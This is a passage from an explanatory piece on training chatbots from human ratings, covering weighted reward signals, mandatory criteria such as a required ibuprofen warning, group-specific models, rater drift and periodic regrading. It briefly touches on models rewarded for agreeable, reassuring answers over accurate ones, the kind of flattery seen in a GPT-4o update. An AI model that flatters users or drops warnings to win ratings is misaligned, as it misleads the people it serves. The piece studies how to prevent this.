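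People also tend to combine separate scores when they have to choose, as OpenAI did when it added its reward signals for GPT-4o into a weighted total. One way to limit the damage is to make some criteria mandatory. If an answer about ibuprofen had to include the warning to earn any points, A would keep its 0.6 and B would get zero, however friendly and clear it was.

Training different models for different groups addresses disagreement between people. In the earlier example of raters split between reassuring and blunt answers, a single model that always reassures matches 58 percent of the raters' choices, while a separate model for each group would match 90 percent. Real preferences are also divided. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three chatbots, nearly half did not choose the agreeable one.

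That is evidence of a need for variety, but it doesn't show how well group-specific models would work. Developers would have to decide who belongs to which group, and would have fewer judgments from each to train on. Such models also wouldn't correct drift in a group's standard. If people who liked reassurance came to want more of it, a model fitted to them would provide more, and its training data would include no judgments from people who prefer blunter answers to offset the change.

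Regular human reading is better suited to finding faults that nobody thought to list, as OpenAI's testers did with the April update and Epoch's staff did with the botched experiment. But reading is slow and expensive, and readers' criteria can change as they read. A developer might therefore mix in advice written by people and include some readers who rarely use chatbots.

Readers could also regrade a few answers from a year earlier at each session, without knowing which ones. The developer would need to compare many readers, because Zhang and colleagues found that one person's repeated ratings are noisy.
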